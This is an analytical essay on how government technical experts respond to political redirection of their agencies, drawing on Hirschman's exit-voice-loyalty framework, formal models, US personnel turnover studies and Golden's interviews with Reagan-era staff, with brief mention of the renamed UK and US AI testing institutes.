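# Exit, voice and quiet resistance by technical staff when politicians redirect their agency

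## What can career experts do when politicians change their agency's purpose?

Governments employ many technical specialists, such as toxicologists, statisticians and computer scientists, who keep their posts when an election brings in new leaders. Those leaders have the right to decide what an agency is for. An engineer who took a government job testing whether a technology is safe for the public may learn from a minister's speech that her agency now exists to help the industry grow. She can look for another job, argue, do the new work, do it with less care, or carry on with the old work and hope her superiors don't object.

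An agency's principal is the elected or appointed politician who has the right to direct it. A career expert is a technical employee hired for skill rather than appointed by the current political leadership. A redirection is a change the principal imposes on the agency's purpose, priorities or permitted outputs.

Politicians have recently changed the purpose of two bodies that test advanced AI models. On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that the new name better matched a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, with orders to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", according to Broadband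 Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It has since been renamed again, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit that evaluates models for safety and capabilities. The second change probably has little to do with the institute, since the whole federal government has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Terrill reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026).

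### Hirschman's argument

Most research on how staff respond when politicians redirect their agency takes its terms from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman that covers firms, political parties and states. Hirschman assumed that every organisation's performance slips now and then, often for reasons its managers could fix if they noticed, and he wanted to know how they find out.

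Customers or members can alert managers to a problem through exit, by no longer buying the product or by quitting, or through voice, by complaining to the managers, to someone above them, or in public. Economists had mostly studied exit and political scientists voice, and Hirschman combined the two in one analysis. Exit takes little effort, but managers see only that sales or membership have fallen and have to look for the cause. Voice takes time and some nerve, but people can use it to tell managers precisely what has gone wrong. For a career expert, exit means choosing to leave the agency (a dismissal does not count), and voice means trying to change its course by objecting, inside or in public.

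The difficulty is that the best critics may leave first. When a firm raises its price, the customers who valued the product least are the first to go. Hirschman noticed that a fall in quality can have the opposite effect. Suppose a state school gets worse while a better private school nearby charges fees. Parents who care little about the teaching stay, because the improvement is not worth the fee to them. The parents who care most pay the fee and leave. They are also the ones who would have sat on committees and written to the head teacher, so the school loses their criticism early.

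Hirschman first saw this pattern in Nigeria, where the railways kept performing badly despite competition from lorries. The shippers with the most reason to complain had switched to lorries, and the public treasury covered the railways' losses, so the railways faced little pressure from either complaints or lost revenue.

In a redirected agency, the experts who care most about the work that politicians have cut are the counterparts of those parents. Whether they leave first depends on their outside option, meaning the best job or platform they could have after leaving, and some of them may have no job offer.

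Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment to the organisation that delays exit. A loyal member stays longer than an indifferent one would, which gives her a reason to try to improve the organisation. She usually expects that she or someone else can still do so. Loyalty does the most good where leaving is easy, because critics there would otherwise leave before speaking up.

Voice also needs a credible threat of exit. A manager who knows that a critic will never leave can hear her out and do nothing, but one who thinks she might leave, and that losing her would hurt, has a reason to respond. This creates some tension in Hirschman's argument, because the option to leave also tempts people to go without complaining. He concluded that voice works best when exit is possible but not too easy.

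The first Trump administration supports his point about the threat to resign, at least at the top of government. Clark (2022), a legal scholar who studied internal resistance and resignations in those years, finds that concerted action is most powerful when a group of powerful officials threatens to resign together. In January 2021, for instance, the Justice Department's leaders told the president that they would all resign if he replaced the acting attorney general with an official willing to dispute the election result, and he dropped the plan. A single analyst in a government laboratory cannot make a comparable threat.

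Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* argues that limited opportunities to leave are part of what drives people to organise and speak. It disagrees with some of Hirschman's later readers, including builders of formal models, who have concluded that power comes only from the ability to leave. Hirschman (1974), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an article that revisits his book of the same title, had already made a similar point about political parties. On the usual theory, the party members farthest from the political centre should be powerless, since they have no other party to go to. Yet they had secured presidential nominations for Barry Goldwater in 1964 and George McGovern in 1972. He thought that people with nowhere else to go use voice with special energy. If that holds for agencies, a specialist whose skill only the government needs could be a more stubborn critic than a colleague with other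 job offers, though her principal has less reason to fear losing her to another employer.

In the same article, Hirschman withdrew two assumptions of his book: that voice is a burden people try to avoid, and that exit is almost no burden for anyone who feels no loyalty. The protests that followed the US invasion of Cambodia in 1970 convinced him that people sometimes want to take part for its own sake, because working for a public good is the closest available substitute for having it. He expected this wherever the public interest was at stake. For example, customers who would simply stop buying a food that tastes worse will protest about one that endangers health. Staff at a safety agency work on dangers of this kind, which is a reason to expect more objections from them than the burden of objecting would suggest.

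Hirschman pointed to firms that have spent time and money teaching a supplier to make a specialised part. Exit would mean paying to teach another supplier, so they complain and negotiate instead. An expert who has spent years learning one agency's data and methods is in much the same position, even if she feels no affection for the agency.

He also made a point that applies well to new technical agencies. People sometimes demand a service before anyone knows how to provide it, and he gave the example of day care for small children, where neither parents nor providers had clear standards of quality. Providers in this position need to learn how to do the work, and they learn far more from detailed complaints than from silent departures. Testing advanced AI models is plausibly such a service. If so, a silent resignation from a new testing body would waste more than one from a passport office,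 because the person leaving may have ideas about how to do the work that nobody has written down.

Hirschman's scheme fits redirection badly in one respect. In his book, an organization's decline is mostly accidental, and its managers have some interest in hearing about it. Politicians who redirect an agency change it on purpose, so they learn nothing new when people who preferred the old purpose leave, and they may be relieved to see them go.

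In 1974, Hirschman considered a similar case when he looked at exit and voice from the point of view of those in charge. In his reading, Fidel Castro wanted to allow very little voice in Cuba but did not want an all-powerful secret police, so he let the disaffected emigrate. This limited dissent, but Cuba lost very many skilled people. A government office is very different from revolutionary Cuba, but politicians who are glad to see objectors leave face a similar loss, which becomes a problem when the new programme turns out to need the skills of those who left.

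### The officials who stayed during the Vietnam War

Near the end of his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman asked why hardly any of the American officials who had privately opposed the escalation of the Vietnam War had resigned in protest. This was puzzling because Americans had a long tradition of leaving what they disliked, beginning with emigration from Europe.

James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who had worked in the State Department and the White House until 1966, described what he called the effectiveness trap in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). An official's main asset is a reputation for being effective, and he loses some of it each time he fights the prevailing policy. So he lets today's decision pass in order to have influence over the next one, and then the same reasoning applies again. Resigning would end his influence altogether. American officials who resigned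 also had no equivalent of the back benches of Parliament, where British ministers can continue the argument. Officials could always say that by staying they might prevent a few bad things from happening.

Hirschman's own contribution concerned the scale of the harm. A diner can escape a bad restaurant by leaving, but an official who resigns from a government at war must still live, like everyone else, with whatever it does next. The more dangerous the policy becomes, the stronger the case for staying, because one person's influence might avert a disaster. This reasoning can therefore keep an official in office indefinitely as things get worse. Hirschman allowed that it might sometimes be sound, but he also saw that it was a convenient excuse for anyone who simply wanted to keep his job. Where nobody can fully escape the consequences, he argued, the real choice is between voice from inside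 and voice from outside, after resigning and stating the reasons.

Thomson called what happened to officials who stayed and objected the domestication of dissenters. When George Ball, the under secretary of state, began to express doubts about the Vietnam War, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and asked for his views from time to time. This let Ball feel that he had fought for the right side and his colleagues feel that they had given it a full hearing, while the escalation continued. President Johnson is said to have greeted his aide Bill Moyers, another doubter, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

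Hirschman explained why tolerating dissenters this way weakens them. Once everybody knows what the dissenter will say, they can discount it before he says it. He is also allowed to dissent only as a member of the team, so he has given up in advance the threat to resign in protest, the one thing that might have worried the president.

Thomson himself conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left sooner, and there is no way to test this. Ball and Moyers were also political figures close to a president, whereas a career chemist who resigns will seldom make the front page and may have a pension to lose. But the mechanism does not seem to depend on rank, since a laboratory director can give the resident sceptic ten minutes at every meeting as easily as a president can.

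In 1974, Hirschman thought that events had mostly confirmed his view, apart from what he called a few interesting exits. He looked forward to Thomas Franck and Edward Weisband's study of resignations from top posts in the United States and Britain since 1900, partly to learn whether people who left silently returned to office more easily than those who gave their reasons. The pattern has since changed. Clark counts more than one hundred federal officials who resigned on principle during the first Trump administration, many of them in concert with others, though this is a small number in a federal civilian workforce of about two million.

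### Neglect, two kinds of loyalty, and quiet resistance

Hirschman's scheme has no obvious place for the employee who stays and says nothing but puts in less effort. In the 1980s the social psychologist Caryl Rusbult and her colleagues, who studied unhappy couples and later unhappy employees, added this as a fourth response, which they called neglect. A neglectful employee comes in late, lets errors through and no longer volunteers for anything.

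The addition also changed the meaning of loyalty. For Hirschman, loyalty was a feeling that influenced whether a person chose exit or voice. In the four-part scheme it became a response, waiting patiently for things to improve, and in later studies of civil servants it often means complying with the principal. An expert who loves her agency, turns down a better-paid job and spends a year arguing against the new policy is clearly loyal in Hirschman's sense, but a study that equates loyalty with compliance would classify her as disloyal. A finding that most staff "were loyal" therefore means little unless the reader knows which sense the researchers used.

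Silence is also hard to interpret. In *The Great Wall of Silence*, a study of authoritarian regimes, Brito Vieira (2020) criticises Hirschman for neglecting silence and makes it a core concept alongside voice and exit. Her point also applies to offices, where silence doesn't always mean neglect. A silent expert may agree with the new policy, fear for her job, or be waiting for the next election while working as hard as ever.

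Quiet resistance means staying in the agency and secretly working against a superior's known wishes. Rosemary O'Leary, a scholar of public administration, calls it guerrilla government.

Quiet resistance differs from neglect in having an aim. Neglect may damage the principal's plans, but only as a by-product of slack work. A quiet resister may work longer hours than any of her colleagues, for instance by maintaining a dataset that her superiors told her to abandon. Quiet resistance also differs from whistleblowing, in which an employee reports what she takes to be wrongdoing to somebody who can act on it, such as an inspector, a legislator or a journalist. Whistleblowing is a form of voice even if she withholds her name, because the complaint has to come to light to do any good, whereas quiet resistance usually works only as long as the principal doesn't notice it. Anonymous leaks about a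 lawful policy are hard to classify as either.

The words "known wishes" exclude much that might look like defiance. The US institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks the institute is to evaluate. A specialist who tested models for biological dangers under the institute's old name, and still does, is doing what her principal asked, whatever she privately thinks of the change. Similarly, in a ministerial statement of 24 February 2025 (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025), the British government raised the possibility that risks will come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. A researcher at the UK institute who studies that possibility can cite the minister's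 statement in support of her work.

Career experts' responses differ in whether they stay at the agency and whether they disagree openly. A staff list usually shows who has stayed. Disagreement is much harder to identify, because employees who comply, put in less effort or secretly resist can all appear to be working normally.

| | Disagreement is open | Disagreement is hidden or absent |
|---|---|---|
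| **Stays** | Voice, including most whistleblowing | Loyalty in the sense of compliance; neglect; quiet resistance |
| **Leaves by choice** | Exit with public reasons (resignation in protest) | Silent exit |

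## Who leaves first, and what does that do to those who stay?

Hirschman expected the people who care most about quality to leave a declining organisation first. Cameron and de Figueiredo's *Quitting in Protest* (2020) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for civil servants. In its mathematical model of a US agency under a hostile president, moderate officials quit, while those with the most extreme policy views may stay because they have the most to gain from the next president.

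### Why moderates quit

The model has two players, a president and an official, and covers two presidential terms. Policy is a point on a line, with current policy at zero, and the two parties' presidents want to move it in opposite directions. Some officials, whom Cameron and de Figueiredo call zealots, care about policy and have a favourite point on the line. Others, called slackers, care only about their wages. A zealot holds the job at the start.

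In Cameron and de Figueiredo's model, each term begins with an election. The president and the official then each decide how hard to work on a new policy proposal. Harder work is more of a burden but more likely to produce a workable proposal. The president chooses between the workable proposals and current policy, and the official either stays to carry out the decision or quits. If she quits, a slacker replaces her and carries it out anyway. The official cannot sabotage the decision, because Cameron and de Figueiredo left sabotage out, as they thought it needed its own analysis.

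In the model, quitting does not change the policy, so the official's only reason to leave is "clean hands". Carrying out a policy she detests is painful, and quitting removes that pain completely. It also ends her influence for good. She therefore quits when the pain of carrying out the present policy is greater than the value to her of still being in office next term.

Here is an example with invented numbers, worked out by the model's rules. Compare two officials who might hold the same post regulating pesticides. Current rules stand at 0 on a scale of strictness. A moderate official would like them at 50, and a more committed one would like them at 200. A hostile president loosens them to −30. The other party has an even chance of winning the next election, and its president would want them at 100. (Each term in the model starts again from 0.)

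The looser rules are 30 points further from what either official wants, so the committed official and the moderate one would each lose 30 points by staying to enforce them. They differ in what they can expect from the next term.

Under a friendly president, the committed official and the president would each work hard enough to have a one-in-two chance of producing a workable proposal. If the president succeeds, the rules go to 100 and the official gains 100 points. If he fails and she succeeds, which happens a quarter of the time, he accepts her proposal of 200 because it is no worse for him than 0, and she gains 200. Her average gain is 100 points, or 75 after subtracting 25 for her effort. Halving that for the uncertain election gives 37.5, which is more than the 30 points she loses now, so she stays.

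The moderate has much less to look forward to. The friendly president's 100 is as far above her favourite point as 0 is below it, so she gains nothing when he succeeds. She gains only when he fails and she has a workable proposal of her own, and she doesn't work hard on one because she has few objections to the current rules. A friendly term is worth about 2 points to her, and an even chance of one is worth about 1, so she quits.

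The committed official's willingness to wait is fragile, though. If the friendly party's chance of winning fell to one in three, she could expect only 25 points and would quit too. She would also quit if the hostile president wanted −100, as far from current policy as the friendly president's 100. In the model she has only one future term to wait for, so waiting is worthwhile only when the hostile policy is fairly mild. Real careers last through several presidents, so more officials may wait than the two-term version suggests.

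An official who is waiting out a hostile president doesn't write proposals, because the president would reject any she liked. A superior could easily mistake her for a slacker.

Moderates can also quit under a president of their own party who goes too far for them. A few stay because they hope to soften later policy, which Cameron and de Figueiredo call "I can make a difference". As the parties take turns in office, moderates leave under both, and the agencies end up with slackers and committed officials at the extremes.

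The president who drives officials out loses little, since the slackers carry out his policy. The loss falls mainly on the next president from the other party, who would have made good use of the people who left. Higher pay could keep these officials in their posts, but a president would then have to pay his opponents extra so that a rival could benefit from their work later.

The model's results depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that quitting brings complete relief. Hirschman's argument about the Vietnam War suggests that it often does not, in which case fewer people should quit than the model predicts. The other is that a slacker can carry out any order. That is plausible when the order is to stop a research programme, but much less so when it is to build a new one that needs rare skills.

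### How the option to leave affects voice

Officials in this model can leave but cannot object. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) allows both. It applies to any organisation with leaders and members, so it can describe a principal and a group of career experts.

Suppose the experts and the principal are dividing something worth 1. If the experts leave, they get *s* from their new jobs and the principal gets *p* from carrying on without them. Together these come to less than 1, so keeping everyone in place creates a gain of 1 − *s* − *p*. If the experts have not organised, the principal offers them exactly *s*, just enough to keep them. If they have organised, they can bargain, and the two sides split the gain equally. The experts then get *s* + (1 − *s* − *p*)/2, so organising is worthwhile only if it costs them less than (1 − *s* − *p*)/2.

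In an invented example, *s* and *p* are both 0.2, and organising reduces the experts' payoff by 0.2. Before that reduction, they get 0.2 if they stay silent and 0.5 if they organise, so they organise. If a better job market raises *s* to 0.6, they get 0.6 from silence and 0.7 from organising, and the extra 0.1 is too small to make up for the reduction. They are better off than before, but they no longer speak up. A good outside option strengthens experts' bargaining position if they organise, but it also makes them less likely to organise. Hirschman had noticed both effects, and Gehlbach showed how they fit together.

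The principal's position matters in the same way. If *s* stays at 0.2 but the principal would do quite well without the experts, say with *p* at 0.6, organising again gains the experts only 0.1, so they keep quiet. Staff whose politicians would be glad to see them go are in a similar situation.

Nobody leaves in Gehlbach's model, because all experts are alike and the leader knows exactly what each one needs in order to stay. He points out that when people differ, leaders may prefer to let the people most likely to criticize them go. East Germany's government encouraged some of its loudest opponents to emigrate while making protest at home dangerous. In his analysis, leaders always gain from making voice harder, but not always from preventing exit.

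In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) ask when a complaint works. In their model, a government takes something worth 1 from a citizen, who can leave, put up with it, or complain at some cost. If she complains, the government either gives it back or ignores her. If it ignores her, she must then leave or put up with the loss.

The three political scientists find that a citizen's complaint succeeds only if she would rather leave than put up with the loss and the government values keeping her more than what it took. Even then, she may not complain. Suppose that getting back what she lost is worth 1 to her, and the effort of complaining reduces that to 0.7 (the figures are invented). She complains and wins if leaving is worth 0.5, but if leaving is worth 0.8 she goes without complaining, even though the government would have given way.

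An observer can therefore learn little about a principal from a resignation. The expert may have left because her principal would have ignored her, or because her new job was so good that she never tried to find out whether he would listen. Silence among those who stay is also hard to interpret, because a principal who depends on experts with good alternatives has a reason not to take away what they value. The most powerful people in an agency may therefore never need to complain. Complaints that fail come from people who misjudge their position, for example by believing that a principal needs them when he doesn't.

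Schoppa, who thinks that being trapped drives people to organise, objects that Clark and colleagues start with people who are already organised. He adds that a protest gives the government information, giving the example of a dictator who wants to raise the price of water. Because everyone needs water, the dictator learns from the first signs of unrest that he has gone too far, well before anyone could overthrow him.

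Schoppa expects leaders to respond to discontent when leaving is either very easy or impossible. Leaders fear losing people if leaving is very easy, and if it is impossible, people organise and leaders hear about the damage. In between, leaving is too hard for the threat to work, but the option still weakens the urge to organise, so leaders can ignore most of the discontent. The argument is theoretical, and Schoppa calls for experiments and observational studies to test it.

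Many technical staff are probably in this middle zone. An experienced government toxicologist can find another job, but she may have to move house, lose part of her pension and lose access to data that only her agency holds. If she protested, she might still tell her minister something he does not know, such as that two programmes he wants to keep depend on the same laboratory as the programme he cut.

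### What US personnel records show

*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) covers the careers of about 3.5 million federal employees between 1988 and 2011, excluding the military departments and all political appointees. The researchers used expert ratings of agencies as liberal, conservative or neither, and counted an agency as mismatched if it was liberal under a Republican president or conservative under a Democratic one. They compared departure rates, allowing for differences in age, education, length of service, occupation, agency and local unemployment.

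Most people stayed. In an average year, 6.2% of all employees left, as did 8% of the career members of the Senior Executive Service, the roughly 7,000 managers who work just below the political appointees. In a new president's first year, 9.3% of these executives left, compared with 7.7% in other years, a difference of about 110 departures. Working in a mismatched agency added half a percentage point to the departure rate in an average year. This effect peaked at 1.7 points in the third year of a presidency and then disappeared.

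Bolton and colleagues estimate how these effects add up over a presidency's first three years. With no change of president, about 20% of senior executives in a well-matched agency high on his agenda would leave in that time. With a new president and a mismatched agency low on his agenda, about 26% would leave. That is a substantial increase, but about three-quarters still stay, and most of those who leave would have left anyway.

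Below the executives, departure rates hardly changed. In the top three grades of the general pay scale, where many experienced specialists work, people were slightly less likely to leave in a new president's first year. Bolton and colleagues suspect they were hoping for the jobs their superiors had just vacated, since the effect was strongest in the grade immediately below the executives.

Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to identify the political leanings of individuals, not just agencies. They found strong partisan cycles among political appointees and none in the civil service. The two results can be reconciled because an extra 110 departures among senior executives would be hard to detect in a workforce of millions, and both teams found that the great majority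 of civil servants do not leave because the other party has won.

In *Executive Control and Turnover in the Senior Executive Service*, Doherty, Lewis and Limbocker (2019) used the first Trump transition to study whether political conflict with a new administration drives career executives out. They followed 821 executives who had described their politics and duties in a 2014 survey, and checked each month from March 2015 to July 2017 whether they were still in government.

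Of the executives, 285 left. Before the election, liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to leave. Doherty and colleagues estimate that 15% of liberals and 6% of conservatives left in the first six months of the Trump administration. Some liberals left between the election and the inauguration, before the new president could act against them. Executives with a wide range of responsibilities also seemed more likely to leave than those with a narrow range, though the evidence for this is weaker. Only about a quarter of the executives invited to take the survey answered it, and the study covers a single change of president.

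Neither of these turnover studies directly tests Cameron and de Figueiredo's most distinctive prediction. If a president's most committed opponents wait him out, departures should rise as officials' views move away from his, then fall among those furthest from him. Doherty and colleagues fitted a straight line from liberal to conservative, which cannot show that pattern. They found that more liberal executives were more likely to leave, which counts against the theory. But fewer than 6% of the executives called themselves very liberal, and an executive's general politics may be a poor guide to how strongly she feels about drinking-water standards, so it is still unclear whether moderates leave first.

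### Resignations, retirements, buyouts and dismissals

Most of these figures count everyone who disappears from the records, whatever the reason. Bolton and colleagues' data do not distinguish employees who quit in protest from those who retire at 65, are fired, or move to the Central Intelligence Agency, whose staff the data leave out. Doherty and colleagues estimate that executives who could already draw a pension were about twice as likely to leave in a given month as those who could not. A new president may well hasten a retirement that was due anyway, which makes the departure only partly a protest.

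Superiors can also push people out without dismissing them. A manual that circulated in the Nixon administration advised appointees to give unwanted civil servants jobs with heavy travel or a posting to another city. Doherty and colleagues describe an Interior Department scientist who had worked on climate change and was reassigned to an accounting office in 2017. If someone in his position resigns, the departure is formally voluntary, even though his superiors did much to cause it.

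Notice & Comment's *Bureaucratic Exit and Loyalty under Trump* cites a *Washington Post* estimate that 71,285 career staff quit or retired in the first six months of 2017, about 20,000 more than in 2009. The increase is weak evidence of a mass protest, because 2009 was a recession year, when few people gave up secure jobs, and the total does not separate resignations from retirements.

Departure counts for 2025 are even harder to interpret. Early that year the second Trump administration offered most federal employees pay until the end of September if they agreed to resign, and it dismissed many recent recruits who were still on probation. Some employees may have taken the offer because they objected to the new policies, others because they expected to lose their jobs anyway or were already planning to retire that autumn. The records can list all of them as voluntary departures. A government-wide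 total for 2025 or 2026 is therefore a poor measure of exit in protest, even if it excludes dismissals.

### Experts with good job offers

Cameron and de Figueiredo left pay out of their main model and describe the market for former officials as a neglected subject. That market may matter more than anything else when technical staff decide whether to leave. The committed pesticide official in the example expected to come out 7.5 points ahead by waiting for a better president. If a chemical company makes her a one-time offer worth 20 points more than her government job, she takes it. When such offers are available, committed officials leave along with moderates, and the order of departure depends less on conviction than on whose skills other employers want.

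Notice & Comment similarly argues that lawyers who can move to law firms and scientists who can move to industry have less incentive to resist from inside. They also have a reason to leave quietly, since former officials who never criticised the agency can return to it more easily.

The kind of job matters as well as the salary. A university post might let an expert continue the same research and criticise the government openly, so she gives up less by leaving than someone whose only offer is unrelated commercial work. She still loses what only the government can provide, such as confidential data or the legal power to inspect a factory.

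A good outside offer makes a specialist's threat to resign credible, but the threat gives her leverage only if the politician in charge needs her. A minister who moves a laboratory from one kind of testing to another still needs people who can run tests, and may make concessions to keep them, since scarce skills are expensive to replace. If he wants the testing to stop, her resignation means he no longer has to reassign her, however scarce her skills are.

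There is little direct evidence on either question. Bolton and colleagues found that senior executives were less likely to leave in states with high unemployment, by about 0.3 percentage points for each extra point of unemployment, while departures among specialist grades did not vary with it. Specialists may still respond to the job market, because a state's unemployment rate is a poor guide to demand for their particular skills. Cryptographers, for example, may have several offers in the middle of a recession.

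Among the executives whom Doherty and colleagues followed, 36% had heard from a private employer about a job in the previous year. Liberals and conservatives were equally likely to have heard from one, so better offers probably do not explain why liberals left at a higher rate after the election. The study does not show whether executives with offers were more sensitive to the change of president, which would be the most useful thing to know about technical staff.

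### The staff who remain

When senior staff leave, the new leadership usually has a say in filling the vacancy. In Cameron and de Figueiredo's model, the replacement is always a slacker. Doherty and colleagues think appointees are more likely to promote a civil servant who agrees with them, which lets a president gain control of an important post without removing anyone. The vacancy also gives an ambitious specialist one grade below a reason to stay, and perhaps to keep her objections to herself.

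The people who stay may also find it harder to organise. Schoppa argues that collective action depends on ties formed over years of working or living together, and that these ties weaken when members come and go. If the departing experts used to draft the joint letters, their colleagues may also struggle to produce new ones.

A departure can also make those who stay more willing to object. When a respected scientist resigns and says why, colleagues may discover that others share their doubts. Something like this happened in East Germany in 1989, when tens of thousands of people fled through Hungary. Their flight showed those who remained how weak the government had become and how many of their neighbours were unhappy, and many then protested. According to research by Pfaff and Kim that Gehlbach cites, protest across East German localities rose with emigration up to a point, then fell as emigration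 grew further. If agencies behave similarly, a few resignations could embolden the remaining staff, while a large wave would leave too few people to object.

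## How did US career staff respond when Reagan's appointees reversed their agencies?

For *What Motivates Bureaucrats?*, Golden (2000) interviewed 70 current and former career officials in 1990 and 1991 to learn what people who stayed in their agencies did there, which personnel records don't show. The officials came from four US agencies whose policies Ronald Reagan's appointees had set out to reverse in the 1980s. Nearly all held senior grades, and all had joined before Reagan took office, so his policies were a change for them.

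Golden picked Reagan's presidency and four agencies because she wanted cases where staff had strong reasons to resist. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set safety standards for cars and ordered recalls. The Civil Rights Division of the Justice Department took discrimination cases to court. The Food and Nutrition Service ran food stamps and school lunches, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated pollution.

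Reagan also tried to control career staff more closely than earlier presidents had. He chose appointees who shared his views, even for posts well below the top, and his budget office cut agencies' funds and held up their regulations. Appointees used loopholes in a 1978 law to transfer or demote career staff they distrusted.

Golden borrowed Hirschman's terms but changed some of their meanings. Her "exit" includes being fired. Her "voice" covers all resistance by people who stay, including foot-dragging and sabotage as well as open argument. Loyalty and neglect are both forms of compliance that differ in motive. Loyal officials carry out a policy because they agree with it or think that elected leaders have the right to decide. Neglectful officials go along because they don't much care, fear for their jobs or see no point in objecting. Neglect usually means slack work, so "passive compliance"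 is a clearer name for this category.

### The lawyers who argued

William Bradford Reynolds ran the Civil Rights Division, which had about 150 lawyers, for seven years under Reagan. He opposed racial quotas and busing pupils to integrate schools, and he preferred to act only where the government could prove intentional discrimination. Some of his lawyers had to ask courts to overturn decisions that the division had worked to win.

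The career lawyers argued with Reynolds constantly, in person and in memos. He listened, and most of them did not fear reprisals. One lawyer had to defend his belief that prisoners were entitled to soap, and eventually got his way, but the lawyers lost more often than they won. They stopped asking for busing and looked for the best remedy Reynolds would accept, such as a good plan for magnet schools, which attract pupils from outside their neighbourhood. In voting cases, a 1982 law allowed them to object to electoral maps with a discriminatory effect, whatever the intent, but they still worked to prove intent because they knew it was more likely to persuade him.

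Career staff sometimes protested as a group. Career lawyers wrote a joint memo protesting the administration's support for Bob Jones University, which banned interracial dating and was fighting to keep its tax exemption. A hundred staff signed a petition for the resignation of an appointee who had written that black pupils were more disruptive in class.

Golden found no sabotage, although the lawyers could easily have slipped a weak argument into a brief. They thought it unethical to lose a case on purpose. If they could not make an argument in good conscience, they asked to be taken off the case. Once Reynolds had made a decision, they tried to win for him. They seldom leaked, and what they did leak was mostly appointees' offensive remarks about race rather than information about cases.

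Golden estimates that at least 25 lawyers quit in protest over the eight years, though most of those she interviewed had other reasons too. Of the 18 lawyers in the section that dealt with prisons and other institutions in 1979, only two were still there in 1984. Reynolds had stopped them from opening investigations, so they had little to do, and they were younger than their colleagues and more hopeful about finding other work. In 1985, while the Senate was considering Reynolds for a promotion, ten of them wrote that they had resigned partly because of his views. He failed to win confirmation, though the letter was at most one reason.

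The division lost 24 lawyers in 1978, under President Carter, and 24 again in 1982, so a count of departures would not have shown any of this. Turnover had always been high, because young lawyers used the division as a step to other jobs. If the interviews are right, lawyers' reasons for leaving had changed by 1982.

The arguments also died down, and by the later Reagan years many lawyers had stopped proposing cases they expected Reynolds to refuse. He had also brought in more appointees and given them some of the controversial cases, which career staff had no chance to influence. Reynolds stayed longer than many of his lawyers, although political scientists often assume that bureaucrats can outlast politicians. The lawyers' objections changed the handling of particular cases but apparently had little effect on the general direction of policy.

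### The engineers who kept quiet

NHTSA's new leaders wanted to help a struggling car industry by reducing regulation. Raymond Peck, a former coal lobbyist who ran the agency until 1983, revoked or delayed 17 safety rules and proposals. He also rescinded its most prominent rule, which required new cars to have air bags or some other automatic protection.

About a dozen staff lobbied Peck separately to keep the air-bag rule. When he called senior officials to his office one Sunday to announce his decision, a few disputed it angrily, and one told him he was completely wrong, but they then let the matter drop. The Supreme Court later overturned his order rescinding the rule as "arbitrary and capricious". Staff told Golden that if Peck had let them write the order, they would have produced one that could survive in court, so he seems to have lost the case partly because he did not use them. They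 disliked the policy but regretted not being able to write a strong order for it, which suggests they were not trying to sabotage it.

Peck and his successor, Diane Steed, usually sent staff proposals back for more research and rarely rejected them, so most of the time staff had no decision to object to. This kind of delay is more often associated with bureaucrats than with appointees. One engineer described a plan to require hooks for child restraints in back seats, at about a dollar a car. Peck kept asking for a hook that would cost 97 cents. Engineers found it hard to refuse more research, and the agency's researchers were fairly content because nobody told them what to study.

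Few people left in protest. Auto safety engineers had narrow skills, and carmakers were hiring fewer of them. The agency shrank by almost 200 full-time employees, but most of them left because they had lost their jobs or feared they would.

Staff complied partly out of agreement. They generally believed in regulation, but many thought that Joan Claybrook, who had run NHTSA under Carter, had issued rules too quickly, and at first they did not mind a slower pace. The only collective protest that Golden found came in 1989, after Reagan had left office. Fifty staff, who evidently regarded the agency's record on recalls during his presidency as their own, signed a letter attacking a consumer group that had criticised it.

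### Five conditions for resistance

From her comparison of these two agencies, Golden drew five conditions that make resistance more likely:

- Staff share an ideology that conflicts with the new leaders'. Of the 17 people at the Civil Rights Division who completed her questionnaire, 12 called themselves liberal and none conservative. NHTSA's 13 respondents divided almost evenly.
- The agency's main profession trains people to argue. Even at NHTSA, most of those who objected were lawyers. Engineers preferred to present the data and leave the decision to somebody else.
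- Staff have a strong esprit de corps, meaning attachment to one another and to the agency's mission. Civil rights lawyers spent months on the road together during trials, and all but one of those interviewed described a strong esprit.
- The agency has a history of success. NHTSA's was full of embarrassments. In 1973, for example, it issued a rule on ignition interlocks, which stop a car from starting until the driver fastens the seat belt, and Congress repealed it after a public outcry.
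- Staff are confident that they can win. A senator asked an NHTSA official in 1974 whether it wasn't better to lose in court than to give in before starting. He answered, "No."

The list is plausible, but we can't tell from two agencies which conditions matter. The Civil Rights Division met all five and NHTSA met hardly any, so any one of them, or none, might explain the difference. The conditions also overlap, since Golden's book treats confidence as a product of an agency's history and esprit, which leaves four separate conditions.

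The case of the Food and Nutrition Service suggests that ideological disagreement is not enough to make staff argue or leave. Eight of the ten staff who completed the questionnaire there were Democrats and none were Republicans. Reagan's appointees wanted to cut spending and limit food aid to the "truly needy", whereas the agency had previously encouraged everyone eligible to apply. Yet staff hardly argued, and turnover stayed at its usual 10 to 12% a year. Appointees had removed three of the agency's four career members of the Senior Executive Service from that rank, and others noticed. One official said there was no gag rule, but that "for survival" nobody told appointees they were killing the programmes.

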